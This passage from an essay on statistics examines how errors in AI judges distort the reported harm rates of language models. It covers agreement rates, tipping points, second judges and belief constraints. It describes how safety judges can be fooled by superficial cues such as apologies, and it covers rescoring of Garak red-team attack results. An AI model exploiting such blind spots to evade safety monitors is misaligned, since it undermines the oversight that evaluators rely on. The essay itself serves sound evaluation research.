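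These judges date from 2024. Their results can't go on a tipping plot, because comparing pairs doesn't produce a sensitivity or a false-positive rate, but the results do give readers a specific reason to suspect differential error. If one model tends to apologize and then comply, a tester should check whether the judge catches those responses as often as it catches the other model's harmful responses.

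### Why a high agreement rate proves little

Testers often defend a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. Dorner and colleagues show how little this restricts the error in a harm rate. The judge's flagged rate differs from the true harm rate by

p − π = (share of responses wrongly flagged) − (share of responses that are harmful but unflagged)

The disagreement rate is the share of responses the judge wrongly flags plus the share it wrongly fails to flag. If the judge is correct on a share r of responses, the flagged rate can be too high or too low by as much as 1 − r. The error is that large when all the mistakes are of one kind, and zero when the two kinds are equally common.

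In the constructed case, a judge at the tipping sensitivity of 0.60 misses 40 harmful responses in a set of 10,000 responses and makes no other mistakes, so it is right 99.6% of the time. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the same judge would be right only 80% of the time.

When two models are ranked, their rates may be off by as much as 1 − r in opposite directions, so the order is certain only if the rates differ by more than 2(1 − r). Leading models often differ by only a few percentage points, so Dorner and colleagues conclude that a tester who assumes nothing else about the judge would need more than 99% agreement on every model.

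Even this strict standard can settle some comparisons. If the 82.9% agreement in *XL-SafetyBench* held for each model, any two models more than 34.2 percentage points apart would be in the right order. Qwen3.5-397B and Llama-4-Maverick are that far apart, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash are not.

A judge can have the same agreement rate on every model and still rank the models in reverse order. Suppose a judge answers two-option questions, gets 84% right, and marks a model correct whenever their answers match. Model A gets 86% right and model B 90%, and both are right wherever the judge is right. The judge then marks a model wrong only when the model is right and the judge is wrong, which happens on 2% of questions for A and 6% for B. It therefore scores A at 98% and B at 94%, although its verdicts are right on 84% of each model's answers.

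The example is extreme, but Dorner and colleagues saw a milder version in real data. Llama-3 70B had 79% accuracy on a general-knowledge benchmark, and using its answers to grade ten leading models produced a badly wrong ranking. A judge that has to recognize harm has a different task from the model it grades, so it may do better.

A judge that often agrees with people can still be misled by wording. In the apology study, the judges agreed with people 62% to 71% of the time, and those that agreed more often were not reliably less affected by apologies and other superficial features. If most safe responses in a test set contain an apology, a judge can score well by looking for one.

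### What a second judge can reveal

A tester with no human labels can still run a different judge on the same responses. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) did this with Garak, an open-source program that sends a model prompts designed to make it misbehave and reports how often they succeed. Most of Garak's built-in detectors look for fixed phrases or patterns. Erez and colleagues replaced them with an AI judge, Grok-4.1, and rescored the same responses.

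More than 5% of the labels changed in 22 of the 25 attack categories, and more than half changed in six. The two methods disagreed on 97% of responses in the "Misleading" category but only 1.3% in "Continuation".

These are disagreements over single responses, and changes in opposite directions cancel out in the reported success rate. Erez and colleagues also estimate that the choice of judge could shift reported rates by up to 33% in either direction. That figure is the share of labels on which Grok-4.1 disagreed with a third judge, GPT-5.2, which they added to and subtracted from the success rate. This is the 1 − r limit again, which is how wrong the rate could be if every disagreement went the same way, not how much any rate actually changed.

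Judged against GPT-5.2's labels, the built-in detectors were right 72% of the time and Grok-4.1 was right 89% of the time. The first author labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. The detectors' accuracy varied widely by category. It was 2% on "Misleading" responses and 100% in a category that tests for known spam and virus signatures. A reader who used the 72% average to judge a result from one category could be badly wrong.

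Swapping one AI judge for another can't reveal mistakes that both make. The swap is more useful for a tipping-point analysis if people read the responses on which the judges disagree.

Suppose a second judge flags 75 of the 10,000 responses in the constructed case, including 55 of the 60 that the first judge flagged. People read only the other 20 and find that 16 are harmful. If the first judge's flags are all correct, there are at least 76 harmful responses, and the first judge's sensitivity is at most 60/76, or 0.79.

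The same counts give an estimate of the first judge's sensitivity. The second judge found 71 harmful responses, and the first judge had caught 55 of them, or 77%. This estimate is fair if the two judges miss harm independently, but too high if they tend to miss the same kinds of harm, because the second judge then mostly finds harm that the first also finds.

AI judges may share blind spots. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, scientists compared the criticisms that three AI models and human reviewers made of 82 research papers. Two AI reviewers of the same paper overlapped on 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. The overlap includes both good and bad criticisms and comes from a different task, but it suggests that AI models tend to notice the same things. A second AI judge is therefore less independent than a human reader would be.

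### Laying a tipping point over a distribution

Once readers have some evidence about the judge, they can plot that evidence as a distribution and mark the tipping point on the plot. *Tipping point analysis in network meta-analysis* (Wang, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach in medicine. A network meta-analysis combines trials of several treatments, including treatments that no trial has compared directly. The model depends on how strongly the results for different treatments are correlated across trials, and the data often contain little information about this correlation.

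Wang and colleagues first estimate the correlation together with everything else, which gives a probability distribution for it. They then repeat the analysis with the correlation fixed at each of 11 percentiles of that distribution, from the 1st to the 99th. A conclusion tips if the 95% interval for the difference between two treatments starts or stops including "no difference".

For 13 of the 112 pairs of treatments, the conclusion tipped somewhere in this range. Six of the 13 tipped between the 25th and 75th percentiles, an interval with a 50% chance of containing the correlation, and two of those six tipped when the correlation was fixed at its median. The other seven tipped only at more extreme correlations. Reporting only that 13 conclusions have a tipping point would leave out how plausible the correlations needed to tip them are.

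In a network of treatments for coronary artery disease, Wang and colleagues plot the tipping points under the estimated distribution and rank three comparisons by the height of the curve at each point. They say that a higher curve means the conclusion is more likely to change. But the probability that a conclusion changes is the area under the curve beyond the tipping point, not its height there. Ranking by height gives the same order as ranking by area when the tipping points lie on the same side of a single peak.

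The method is easy to apply to a judge. Suppose people labelled 50 responses as harmful and the judge caught 45 of them. If every sensitivity was equally likely beforehand, the probability that the judge's sensitivity is below 0.74 is about 0.4%, and the probability that it is below 0.60 is about two in a million.

Those probabilities depend on a distribution that assumes the 50 labelled responses resemble the rest. That assumption can fail badly, as the HarmBench classifier's results on stories show. A more realistic distribution would allow the error rates to vary between datasets, as in the Santa Clara survey. Eiras and colleagues tested four judges on four styles, which gives 16 measured sensitivities. Four of them, all from ShieldGemma, are below 0.60, and another is below 0.74. Sixteen results from four judges are far too few to define a distribution, but they suggest that two in a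 million is too low a probability for a judge that nobody has tested on the responses in question.

### Turning a belief into a constraint

Shen and colleagues use beliefs about the judge more strictly. Their method finds the harm rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate that best fit the human labels and the judge's flags, with the error rates restricted to chosen ranges. For example, a belief that the judge catches between 80% and 95% of harmful responses rules out any sensitivity outside that range.

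The plausible range for each rate could come from earlier experience with the judge, but in their experiments Shen and colleagues calculate it from the human labels. They use an interval that has a 75% probability of containing the rate, which narrows as the number of labels grows. If the judge catches 45 of 50 positive cases, the interval for sensitivity runs from 0.83 to 0.93.

The constraint makes estimates steadier. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot responses, it reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%. The reduction reached about 30% with separate ranges for the judge's higher-confidence and lower-confidence judgments. The benefit was largest when human labels were scarce.

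A range that works for making an estimate can be too narrow for testing a conclusion. In the constructed case, assuming that the judge's sensitivity is at least 0.83 keeps the corrected harm rate at or below 0.72%, which guarantees that the model passes. But a 75% interval leaves a one-in-four chance that the true sensitivity lies outside it. A tester who wants to know whether the verdict could be wrong should use much wider ranges and check the combination of error rates least favorable to the model.

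Shen and colleagues also show that if the tester fixes both rates at slightly wrong values, having the judge label more responses does not remove the resulting error in the estimated harm rate. At a harm rate of 1%, a one-percentage-point error in f shifts the estimate 99 times as much as a one-percentage-point error in sensitivity, the same factor as the slope of the tipping line.

Most people's beliefs about a judge are imprecise. Someone may reasonably say that it catches "most" harm, but a belief that it raises false alarms on "a few per cent" of responses is useless when the limit is 1%. The tester can avoid this problem for a "safe" verdict by setting the false-alarm rate, f, to zero, but a ranking or a claim that harm is present needs precision that only labels can provide.

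### Objections to judging by plausibility

Bayesian statisticians could object that "plausible" is just an unstated prior. A tester who calls a tipping sensitivity of 0.60 implausibly low must already have a belief about how sensitivities are distributed. In a full Bayesian analysis, the tester would at least have to state that belief.

Whether the error rates are plausible is a matter of judgment, but the tipping line is the same whatever anyone believes, so a reader who distrusts the tester can compare it with ShieldGemma's 0.50 instead of WildGuard's 0.98. The tester should support the verdict with a reason others can check, such as "A sensitivity below 0.60 is implausible because the judge caught 45 of 50 harmful responses from this evaluation." Writing down the plausible range before computing the tipping point also helps, because someone who already knows that the answer is 0.60 may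 be drawn to 0.65 as the lower limit.

Testers can also choose favourable values, and this objection is harder to answer. Assuming a false-positive rate of 0.4% lowers the tipping sensitivity from 0.60 to 0.20, which almost any judge could exceed. In the registry example, an illustrative factor of one-third had a similar effect. Testers can also choose a favourable benchmark by citing the best published judge, much as a study can compare a hidden confounder with a trivial measured one.

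If a tester publishes the number of flags and responses, anyone can redraw the tipping line, which removes much of this freedom. Using the worst case for the second unknown removes more of it. Wang and colleagues test the same 11 percentiles for every comparison, so they can't pick convenient values for each one. A tester can still choose a lenient definition of harm, and then even a perfect judge would give a misleading harm rate.

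Finally, readers may treat the tipping point as a pass mark. A sensitivity of 0.61 gives a harm rate of 0.98%, and 0.59 gives 1.02%. The verdict changes, but the model's behaviour is practically the same. For this reason, Wang and colleagues warn against relying on yes-or-no conclusions alone and recommend also looking at the size of the effect and the width of the interval. For the judge that caught 45 of 50, a tester could report a harm rate between 0.63% and 0.76% across the believable range of sensitivities, before allowing for chance in the number of flags.

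None of these papers tested how well readers make such judgements. Researchers could do so fairly simply by showing people an evaluation and its tipping point, asking how likely the judge's sensitivity is to be above it, and comparing the answers with human labels that they had not seen. It would be worth first giving some participants a sensitivity measured on another dataset, to find out whether they allow for the change in material or just repeat the number.
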